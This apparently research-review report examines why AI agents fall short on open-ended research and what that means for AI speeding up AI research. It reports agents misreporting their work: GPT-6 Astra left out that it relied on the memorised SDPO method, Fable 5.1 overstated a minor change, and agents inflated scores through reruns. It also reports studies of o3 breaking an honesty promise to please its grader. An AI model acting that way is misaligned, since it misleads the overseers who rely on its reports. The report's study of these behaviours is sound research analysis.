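GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing its report. Their training data was more recent and probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch could therefore test whether they were able to use the method, but not whether they would have discovered it. Epoch also reran Fable 5 with the text of the paper supplied.

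| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Apparently copied earlier methods | 15% to 35% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Its own technique, with repeated runs | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Rebuilt part of SDPO | Best score of the agents, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it | Below SDPO |
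| Claude Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Free to implement SDPO | Below SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", so it clearly knew about the method. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO or say that it had built on existing work. Owen and Bye think memorisation accounts for most of its score. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

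Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The clearest evidence that carrying them out is a bottleneck comes from the run in which Fable 5 was given the paper. If it had lacked only the idea, the paper would have been enough.

An agent that remembered the main idea of the published method could still get poor results if it left out one of the details. The teacher and the student are the same model, so the code has to prevent training from changing the teacher's predictions directly. Otherwise the teacher can drift towards the student and stop using the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues also found that training became much more stable when they made the teacher change more slowly than the student and used a different measure of the distance between the teacher's and student's predictions.

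Early results can also mislead. After one hour of training on materials science, Qwen3-8B scored 72.1% with SDPO and 74.3% with GRPO. After five hours, SDPO led 78.4% to 77.1%. An agent that stopped after the first hour would have had reason to drop SDPO. Owen and Bye don't attribute Fable 5.1's negative experiments to short runs, but the agent still had to decide whether the idea was bad, its program was faulty or the run was too short. The score looks much the same in all three cases. GPT-6 Astra faced a similar choice in Epoch's staff tasks, when it blamed other models for failures that its own token budget had caused.

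A careful person who rebuilt SDPO from the paper might also fall slightly short of the published score. Hübotter and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy after five hours and reported the highest accuracy within that time, so their figures probably include a little luck. Running their released code in Epoch's setup would give a fairer target for agents that already know the method.

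TasteVal suggests that the conclusion about execution has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts there while another AI agent ran its experiments, so AI agents can carry out some machine-learning research well enough. But each run in TasteVal had only about 1/75 of the computing budget in InnovationEval, and Opus 5.5 could plan the experiments without also having to write the code or keep track of the training runs. Execution is probably a bigger obstacle when experiments are long and the training method easily becomes unstable.

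### How far the result reaches

InnovationEval has so far used only one target paper, whose method, SDPO, improves one stage of training. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks involved in research at an AI company, from choosing experiments to keeping large clusters of chips running. An agent could fail to invent a training method and still do many of these tasks. It might also have done better with a different target, such as a faster way to run a model, where each test takes seconds.

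SDPO is a demanding standard of comparison because it is the work of eleven researchers and, like Snyder's papers in SnyderBench, was chosen after it had succeeded. The 15% score therefore doesn't measure how well Sol did compared with a typical researcher using the same computing. Measuring that would require giving human researchers the same goal, baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours.

There were also too few attempts to tell whether the models can't make such a discovery or only rarely do. If an agent had a 20% chance of finding a method as good as SDPO, five independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time. That 20% chance could be extremely valuable to a company, which could run many agents and use the best method any of them found. This is a reasonable way to make discoveries, as long as someone retests the winning method before trusting its score.

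Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's models could do at the time. According to R&D World, Anthropic limits Fable 5 on frontier AI research tasks for safety reasons, which kept another research team from testing the model fully. If the limits also applied in Epoch's sandbox, they could partly explain why Fable 5 failed to improve on the baseline and had trouble with the paper.

Newer models have already overtaken the ones tested. By November, Hong was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's staff tasks. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models of a year earlier would have. But running the newest models on the same problem can't show whether they have become better at discovery, because they have probably read the answer. Each version of the test needs a paper newer than the models' training data. Epoch plans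 to repeat the method with other papers.

Two other tests from 2026 led to similar conclusions by different methods. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies and argues that the benchmarks behind much of the excitement about self-improvement cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In November, the company Synthetic Sciences released FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges in machine learning. Agents have 12 hours and access to H100 chips. They design their own experiments and, unlike in InnovationEval, their own evaluation metrics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models fell below the target.

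## Why agents do worse: the explanations tested against the cases

InnovationEval and FrontierML show that agents fell short but not why, as do most of the earlier cases. One possible explanation is that developers train models mainly on work that a program can check. Agents may also wait for someone to tell them what to do, or be unable to judge how good their work is. They may make ordinary mistakes that add up over a long task. Or the tests may make open-ended work look worse than it is. Several of these explanations could be true at once. The best evidence for telling them apart comes from experiments in which agents did the same task under two conditions.

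### Training on work that a program can check

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. With verifiable rewards, as in GRPO, a program called a grader sets the reward by scoring the model's answers. On a coding problem, for example, the grader runs the model's code through tests, and training makes the model more likely to write code like that in the attempts that passed.

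This training works only where a program can mark the result, as it can for "compute mean revenue by region" but not for "tell me what matters here". Developers can use a model judge for open requests, but the training then rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. If the choice of training tasks explains the gap, agents should do worst on work that programs can't check, and the gap should widen as developers train more on tasks that programs can check.

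Mathematics suits this training unusually well. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. It needs no reference answer, so developers can reward a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Developers have no such checker for new findings in data, because a chance pattern in last year's sales can pass an automated test on the same data. Even in mathematics, the checker doesn't assess whether a statement was worth proving.

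Success in mathematics doesn't prove that training causes the gap, because developers can use a checker to train the model and the agent can also use one while it works. The fly study has the same problem. Agents did well at keypoint tracking, which developers can easily train models to do, but the agents could also compute an error after every change. DataClawBench comes closer to separating the two effects. A program could check most of its answers during training, but the agent gets no feedback as it works, and the best model of October 2026 still missed 28% of the questions. Either developers had done little training on messy data, or such training isn't enough when the agent can't check its answers as it works. Companies rarely publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't tell which.

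Research on reward-seeking shows more directly what this training does to a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behaviour developers intended, a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that does what its developers intended.

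Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain habit and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party likes, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Any difference in how the copies behave then shows whose preference the model follows. The team tested the method on three versions of an open model, trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

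The team then tested saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
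|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large effect came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. Harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed the same trend. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other parties changed less. In a hand-picked example, a user asks for an odd number, but the surrounding data show that the grader rewards even ones. A late version of o3 satisfies the grader instead of the user.

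Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model may behave badly where there is no grader, because nothing then ties its behaviour to what its developers intended. This could explain poor performance on open-ended work, since an agent that has learned to work out what the grader checks would have nothing to aim at when asked to explore a dataset. But the experiments measured whose preference a model follows when preferences conflict, not how well it explores. They are better evidence about misconduct, such as the reruns for a lucky score in InnovationEval, than about missed findings.

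More varied training may strengthen reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

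Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. If they are split evenly among ten kinds of problem, a trick that works on only one kind has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it has 100. The habit of working out what the grader checks can earn a reward in all 100,000 attempts either way, but so can good habits, such as testing code or reading the data before choosing a method. Varied training could therefore make agents better at exploring, but we can't tell from this argument alone which general habits training will reinforce most.

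The effect in o3 may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but did not find it. The two models' training probably differed in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that RLVR need not produce reward-seekers.

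Researchers could also use Olmo to test directly whether training on checkable work causes the gap. They could give both versions the same data task in a well-specified and an open-ended form. If it does, the gap between the two forms should be wider in the later version.

### Waiting for instructions

An agent might be capable of open-ended work but not begin it until someone says exactly what to do. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *Read and Ignore* by changing the instruction while keeping the files the same. They built four folders, each with the records of one public service: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. The folders contain unfinished work, such as a review awaiting a decision, a gap in the records, or an unfair allocation that can be seen only by comparing several files. The team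 that keeps each folder has the authority to deal with all the unfinished work in it.

The agent had up to 50 turns, in which it could read and write files, run Python and declare itself finished. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it, and nobody replied to it. Most of the ten models in the main experiment were small or more than a year old, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

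There were three degrees of instruction:

| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "Do what you want." | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Directed: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
| Explicit: "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory." | 50.0% | 86.0% |

"Produced something" means that the agent wrote a file or set itself a task. In 80.3% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, the agent was idle, which means it wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In another 2.7%, it stopped after reading. In 6.3%, it wrote only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file. In 9.3%, it wrote something that agreed with the records, and in the remaining 1.4%, it wrote a file that contradicted them.

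Pointing the agents to the files made little difference. The directed figures in the table cover nine models, which produced something in 17% of their open-ended runs. These models worked on a piece of unfinished business in 4.3% of open-ended runs and 3.1% of directed ones. They often noticed it, though, naming at least one piece in 72% of open-ended runs and 59% of directed ones.

Having real work in the folder also made little difference on average. In an earlier experiment with a nearly empty folder, the same ten models produced something in 16.0% of runs. But some models changed a lot, in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% in the nearly empty folder to 32.2% in the public-service ones, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. Much of what Llama wrote was boilerplate.

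It isn't clear that the idle agents were waiting for an instruction. In 32.4% of open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed one, but in 51.7% it wrote no file and didn't say this. Agents also couldn't ask questions, so a run counts as idle even where a sensible assistant would have asked one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Kozachek and Srivastava added for the directed instruction, said it needed an instruction in 97% of its runs but still worked on unfinished business in 87%. An agent may therefore be able to continue without an instruction even when it says it needs one.

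Going ahead without an assigned task can also lead to errors. 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs ended with a file that contradicted the records. For some employers, an idle agent is the better choice. A European university used this test to choose an assistant for advising applicants and picked Mistral-Small-2603, which rarely wrote anything but produced no files that contradicted the records. An agent that is told "You have no assigned task" and leaves a hospital's staffing plan alone has arguably done the right thing.

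The explicit instruction raised output a great deal, but it also made the task easier. Summarising a folder is much simpler than resolving a staffing gap, and half of the agents given this instruction didn't open the records. Naming one unresolved problem in the instruction would have shown whether the agents could resolve it. Without that test, we can't rule out that the agents were unable to do the work rather than unwilling to start it.

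Waiting for instructions explains little in the other cases, where agents were told to produce something and started working. A weaker explanation, that agents don't pursue a line of inquiry until someone suggests it, fits Qwen3-Next's gain on the company data in Deep Data Research. But the strongest models in DataClawBench gained nothing from a description of the data, so the best agents seem to need less prompting than older ones.

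### Judging the work and knowing when to stop

If agents can't tell good work from bad, they should improve when someone else supplies the judgment. The code reviews of the mouse studies support this, since both Claude and Codex caught many more of the known mistakes when they had a correct solution to compare with. The code and the reviewer were the same in both conditions, so the difficulty of the original task can't explain the difference. However, the reviewers were judging another agent's work rather than their own, and comparing two programs is easier than finding a mistake in one.

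The body-tracking agents often submitted a version worse than an earlier one, which is an example of agents misjudging their own work. Epoch's agents preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests the same problem.

In other cases, agents recognised flaws in their work but left them in place. Many agents in *Into the Unknown* reported a shortfall without fixing it, and the models in InnovationEval recognised that their reruns would inflate the score. A better sense of quality would not have helped these agents, because they had already identified the problem. Training that rewards a finished submission more than a sound one could produce this behaviour, although neither study tested that.

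Poor judgment could also explain why agents stop at the wrong time, but they err in both directions. Agents in Deep Data Research tended to stop too soon, whereas most of those working in the public-service folders never stopped. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents used 27.3% of all turns to reread files. In one open-ended run, Mistral-Small-2603 opened the same introductory file on its first and last turns. With the explicit instruction, DeepSeek-V3 finished its summary in three turns, while Llama-3.1-8B kept rewriting its summary for all 50.

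An explanation that covers both stopping too early and never stopping is hard to disprove unless it predicts when each will happen. One possibility is that agents stop once they have something that looks like the required result. An agent that has to produce a report will stop at the first plausible draft, while an agent with no required output has no obvious point to stop. This fits both sets of runs but not Llama, which had to produce a summary and kept going, though Llama was also one of the weakest models in the test.

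A missing criterion is not the only reason for stopping early, either, since autoresearch agents often did so even with a score to improve.

### Ordinary error over many steps

Open-ended tasks may be hard mainly because they are long, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If so, a well-specified task of the same length should be about as hard.

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 210 tasks, some open-ended and some well-specified. In 100 of them, the agent receives a database and an open-ended business question, and writes a report with recommendations. In another 30, it receives a detailed specification, averaging about 31,000 tokens, and has to build a whole system of tables in which later tables depend on earlier ones. The other 80 involve changing or designing such a system.

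The building tasks show that ordinary errors can accumulate and greatly lower an agent's score even when the specification leaves little to decide. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 62% when the grader gave each table correct inputs and marked it separately. Its score fell to 31% when an error in one table also cancelled the marks for every table that depended on it.

On the open-ended business questions, GPT-5 scored 51% and the other eight models scored 42% or less. Lei and colleagues sorted these questions by purpose. Agents did best on descriptive questions, which ask what happened. Their scores dropped sharply on diagnostic questions, which ask why it happened, and strategic questions, which ask what to do about it. The drop may be due to openness, but it may also be due to the number of steps, since explaining a fall in profit takes more steps than measuring it.

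Most of the errors were technical. Lei and colleagues attribute about 59% of the failures to calculating and running code, 21% to planning and 20% to interpreting the results.

The marking scheme probably exaggerates this pattern. Lei and colleagues marked the reports partly against a rubric that gives accuracy 66% of the weight and insight only 20%, so most of the lost marks would concern accuracy even if agents were equally weak at everything. Even so, eight of the nine models earned a smaller share of the available marks for accuracy than for insight or completeness. GPT-5 earned 44% of the marks for accuracy, 57% for insight and 64% for completeness.

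The label "calculation error" may also be too narrow, since correct arithmetic on the wrong data gives a wrong number too. Most errors in the October 2026 rerun of DataClawBench were of this kind, and some of those in the business reports may have been as well. Alternatively, newer models may have stopped making the calculation slips that were common in 2025.

If errors occur at random, an agent's results should vary from run to run. Most models in the supplier study fit this prediction, but the leaders on the July 2026 leaderboard don't. Agents in the fly study also did worse on three separately scored stages within the full pipeline than on the same stages alone, which accumulated error can't explain.

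### How much of the gap comes from measurement

Different scoring rules can hide the gap or even reverse it. GPT-5 scored 64% when Lei and colleagues asked it to design a data system from a broad business requirement, a fairly open-ended task, and 31% when it had to build one from a detailed specification. All seven models in this part of the benchmark did better at designing than at building. The two scores aren't comparable, though, because a model judge gave partial credit for the designs, whereas a program required each table to match its reference and gave no credit for anything that depended on a faulty one.

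The marks for the business reports have a different peculiarity. The rubric accounts for 60% of the score, and a comparison with five baseline reports accounts for the other 40%. For that comparison, a judge decides whether the agent's report is better than, equal to or worse than each baseline in readability, depth and charts. The score is the share of wins minus the share of losses, with a minimum of zero, so a report that merely equals the baselines earns nothing. If it also satisfies every item in the rubric, its total is

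0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%.

On a well-specified task, an agent that equals the reference answer gets 100%.

The choice of judge also changes the scores. On a sample of tasks, GPT-5 scored from 54% to 72%, depending on which of five models judged it. Four of the judges ranked the seven agents in the same order, and the fifth ranked them in almost the same order. This kind of benchmark is therefore good for comparing agents, but not for measuring how far any of them is from doing the job.

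People can agree well about open-ended work if they have detailed criteria. Lei and colleagues measured agreement between human graders on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The graders reached 0.91 on the rubric's individual items but only 0.60 when judging which report was more readable. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, practitioners rated how substantial the agents' files were, and their agreement was 0.36.

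Skilled analysts also disagree about the answers themselves. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team chose its own statistical methods and which other factors, such as a player's position, to account for. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin colour makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Neither the teams' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work explained much of the variation.

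A benchmark that took one team's verdict as the right answer would fail many of the others. If we pick two of the 29 teams at random, the chance that they agree on whether there is a significant effect is

(20/29 × 19/28) + (9/29 × 8/28) ≈ 0.56.

If the grader used a random team's verdict as the reference, an agent as good as these researchers would therefore score about 56% on this question on average. DataClawBench, Deep Data Research and *Into the Unknown* have no human scores for comparison, so a low score on their open-ended tasks doesn't show that agents do worse than people.

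This kind of disagreement matters less where the benchmark has a definite answer, as in DataClawBench and the supplier study. It also can't explain why the same agent does better on the same task after getting help. The agents in *VisAudit* repaired more charts when someone told them what was wrong, although the charts and the standard for a full repair were the same.

### Which comparisons hold the task constant

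The table compares the cases with the five explanations, labeled training, waiting, judgment, error and measurement. An entry under "Fits" is a result that the explanation would predict, but it doesn't prove the explanation.

| Case | What differs | Same task? | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of o3 | Amount of reinforcement learning | Yes | Training | – |
| DataClawBench | Whether agents get a description of the data | Yes | Waiting, for weaker models | Waiting, for the strongest models |
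| Reviews of mouse-study code | Whether reviewers get a correct solution | Yes | Judgment | Measurement |
| *VisAudit* charts | Whether agents know the fault | Yes | Judgment | Measurement |
| Supplier study and July leaderboard | Chance, between repeated runs | Yes | Error, for most models | Error, for the leading models |
| Fly stages, alone and in the pipeline | Size of the whole job | Nearly | Judgment about when to stop | Error carried over from earlier stages |
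| Deep Data Research | Whether agents get questions | Partly | Waiting | Measurement |
| Public-service folders | Wording of the instruction | Partly | Waiting | – |
| Fly stages, with and without a score | The stage itself | No | Training, judgment | – |
| Autoresearch | No version without a score | No | Training, judgment | – |
| Business questions | Purpose of the question | No | Error, measurement | – |
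| Epoch's staff tasks | Type of work | No | Judgment, measurement | – |
| SnyderBench | Choosing a question or designing a study | No | Training, measurement | – |
| *Into the Unknown* | No well-specified version | No | Error | Judgment, where agents reported the shortfall |
| InnovationEval | No well-specified version | No | Training | Judgment, where agents knew that reruns inflate scores |

Most comparisons that keep the task constant involve narrow jobs, such as reviewing code or repairing a chart. Deep Data Research and the public-service folders are closer to exploration, but in both, the more specific instructions also made the task easier.

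Poor judgment is the best-supported explanation, because the code-review and chart-repair experiments both changed the help an agent received without changing the work. Neither experiment asked an agent to decide what was worth finding, so applying their results to exploration is still an inference. Poor judgment also doesn't explain why some agents saw a fault and left it there. A more likely cause of that behavior is what training rewarded, though the evidence comes mainly from versions of a single model.

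## What the gap means for AI that improves AI

AI companies already give agents a large share of the research that produces better AI systems. They mostly leave it to people to choose what to investigate and to judge the results, and agents have often done badly at both. People could therefore become the limit on how fast AI improves itself, but only if AI research requires their judgment and they keep using it.

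### What the companies report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

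An intern in this sense needs someone to specify its work, so OpenAI's claim is compatible with agents' poor results on open-ended tasks. According to the company's figures for the six months before the report, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using the list of research tasks that Epoch AI published in June. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' text. That fraction may understate how much planning the agents do, because planning takes few words. An agent could choose every experiment in a project in one page and then write thousands of lines of code to run them.

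OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", updated the figures in November. In October, agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

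OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, agents succeed at 23% overall. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and delegate more easy tasks, so that 72% are easy, the success rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift toward harder tasks would instead hide some of the agents' progress, and OpenAI said in its September report that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time.

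Anthropic measures how much of its work is led by its model Claude, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A broad request leaves more for the agent to decide than an intern's assignment does. But the figure may be too high, because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and the models in Epoch's staff tests preferred their own output to better human work.

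### Success rates and specification

Researchers have long expected agents to take over the well-specified parts of AI research first. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work only partly fit this expectation. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

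Code of this kind can usually be specified quite well. The new program should give the same outputs as the old one and run faster or more cheaply, and automatic tests can check both. An agent that monitors a training run, by contrast, may have to decide for itself what counts as a problem. If specification were all that mattered, agents should have done better at the coding than at the monitoring.

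Serving code may be harder. It has to work with large existing systems and specialised hardware, and one mistake can stop everything. People also have more reason to step in when code will run in a product, and a task where they step in doesn't count as an unaided success. Monitoring may be easier to score well on. If nothing is wrong in 75% of checks, an agent that always reports no problems will be right 75% of the time, so a success rate alone doesn't show how many real problems an agent missed.

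The statistics may also leave out much of the most open-ended work. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It's much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an agent picked a good question, so the excluded tasks were probably less well specified than the rest. OpenAI has since updated its method.

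The researchers' own accounts fit the earlier cases better. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

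### How the slowest part limits the whole

Even if agents become extremely fast at the work they can do, the rest still takes time. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents can do 70 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes seven days. People still need 30 days for the rest, so the project takes 37 days and goes 100/37 ≈ 2.7 times faster. In general, if agents do a share p of the work k times faster, then

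speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If agents can do 70% of the research (p = 0.7), the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, however fast they are. Making them 100 times faster instead of ten increases the overall speed-up only from 2.7 to about 3.3. If they stay ten times faster but can do 90% of the research, it rises to 5.3. On this argument, agents that learn to do open-ended work would speed up research more than agents that get faster at well-specified work.

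Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons similarly about coding at Anthropic, though he notes that others at METR disagree. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, even the amount of code can grow only up to a limit, however fast coding becomes. For example, if coding takes half of everyone's time, the amount of code can at most double. A company whose code output rises much more than this has either found a way around the bottleneck or started writing code it wouldn't have bothered with before.

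The 70% in the example is illustrative, and the result also depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens to the 100-day project when one of them is false.

| Change to the example | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 days | 2.7 |
| Checking the agents' work takes people another 20 days | 57 days | 1.8 |
| 20 of the agents' 70 days are waits for computers, which stay the same | 55 days | 1.8 |
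| People and agents work at the same time | 30 days | 3.3 |
| Agents take over another 20 days of people's work, at ten times the speed | 19 days | 5.3 |
| Agents help people do their part twice as fast | 22 days | 4.5 |
| Trial and error makes 20 days of people's work unnecessary | 17 days | 5.9 |

The extra checking is a realistic concern. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Programs can check many mathematical proofs, so checking could take longer in fields without such programs.

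Computing capacity is another limit, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing capacity had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the ceiling. Karpathy's autoresearch agent didn't need to choose its changes well because it could try hundreds of them. If experiments are cheap enough, a company can replace some of its researchers' judgment with more attempts. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For instance, they might not need to write each other memos summarising their findings if they can communicate in other ways. Some of the 30 days of human work would then be needed only because of how people do research,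 and agents could skip it.

The ceiling for today's models may not hold for the next generation. If this year's research produces agents that can do 90% of the work, next year's research will speed up again. The gap therefore slows self-improvement while it lasts, but we can't infer from this argument how long it will last.

A speed-up below the ceiling can still be very large. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. At 2.7 times the normal speed, a year's progress would take about four and a half months.

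### Evidence on the whole process

A randomized trial in another field gives some support to the idea of a bottleneck. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, its coding agent, and compared them with a control group. After six months, the scientists with access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. Faster data work seems to have made projects easier to start, while something else limited how many they finished.

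However, six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still turn into papers. The two groups also differed only modestly in AI use, which was unlikely to produce a large difference in papers. For example, 42% of the scientists with access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

In AI research, METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined tasks. By October 2026, they were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

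An acceleration of 1.9 is well below the ceiling of 3.3 in the example, but it doesn't confirm the arithmetic. Agents could produce that speed-up by doing about 53% of the work ten times faster, or about 71% of it three times faster. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth, and benchmark scores can also improve faster for reasons other than faster research, such as more computing power.

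### Research that already has a score

The case against a lasting slowdown starts with the fact that much AI research has a score. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. A program computes the loss on text the model hasn't seen, so agents can use it the way autoresearch agents use their score. Models with lower loss are generally more capable.

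In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

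The loss here is the log-perplexity, which is the average of −log(probability) over all the tokens in the code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.022 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2% higher on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% higher. At the new rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous three years.

Cotra and colleagues point out that standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing, would suggest a slowdown, which makes the acceleration striking. But the record has only 13 models, and few of them can be from the months since February. The second line also starts where the data seem to bend. In Deep Data Research, an agent split a person's phone records at day 28 for the same reason and overstated its finding. A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss for these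 reasons, but its exact size is uncertain.

We also can't tell from the record what caused the acceleration. More computing, better training data and new ideas from people could all have contributed. OpenAI's researchers credited agents with helping to generate pretraining insights only for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most recent models, so agents' ideas may not explain how the acceleration began. Agents could still have contributed by writing code and running experiments. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

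A fixed score doesn't guarantee discoveries, though. The agents in InnovationEval had one, but the better agent achieved as little as 15% of the human researchers' gain. The agents' experiments took a lot of time and compute, so they could try only a few ideas. Researchers can test many pretraining ideas on small models first, which takes less compute, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

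As models improve, they may also get better at work that has no score, and METR's November 2026 update suggests that this is happening. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now succeed half of the time on work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or grows about tenfold each year.

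If agents were not improving at hard-to-score tasks, the unspecified part of research would limit progress for a long time. Improvement on those tasks makes this less likely, but the gap can still widen if agents improve faster on easy-to-score tasks. Suppose ability on easy-to-score tasks doubles every four months and ability on hard-to-score tasks every eight. After two years, the first has grown 64-fold and the second eightfold. Agents would be far better at hard-to-score work, but it would be a bigger bottleneck relative to the rest of research.

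There is some evidence that AI has improved faster on tasks whose answers are easier to check. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The SnyderBench results also fit this pattern, since most of the newest models beat the human scholar on research design but still lost to him on choosing questions.

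### Whether agents could write the specifications

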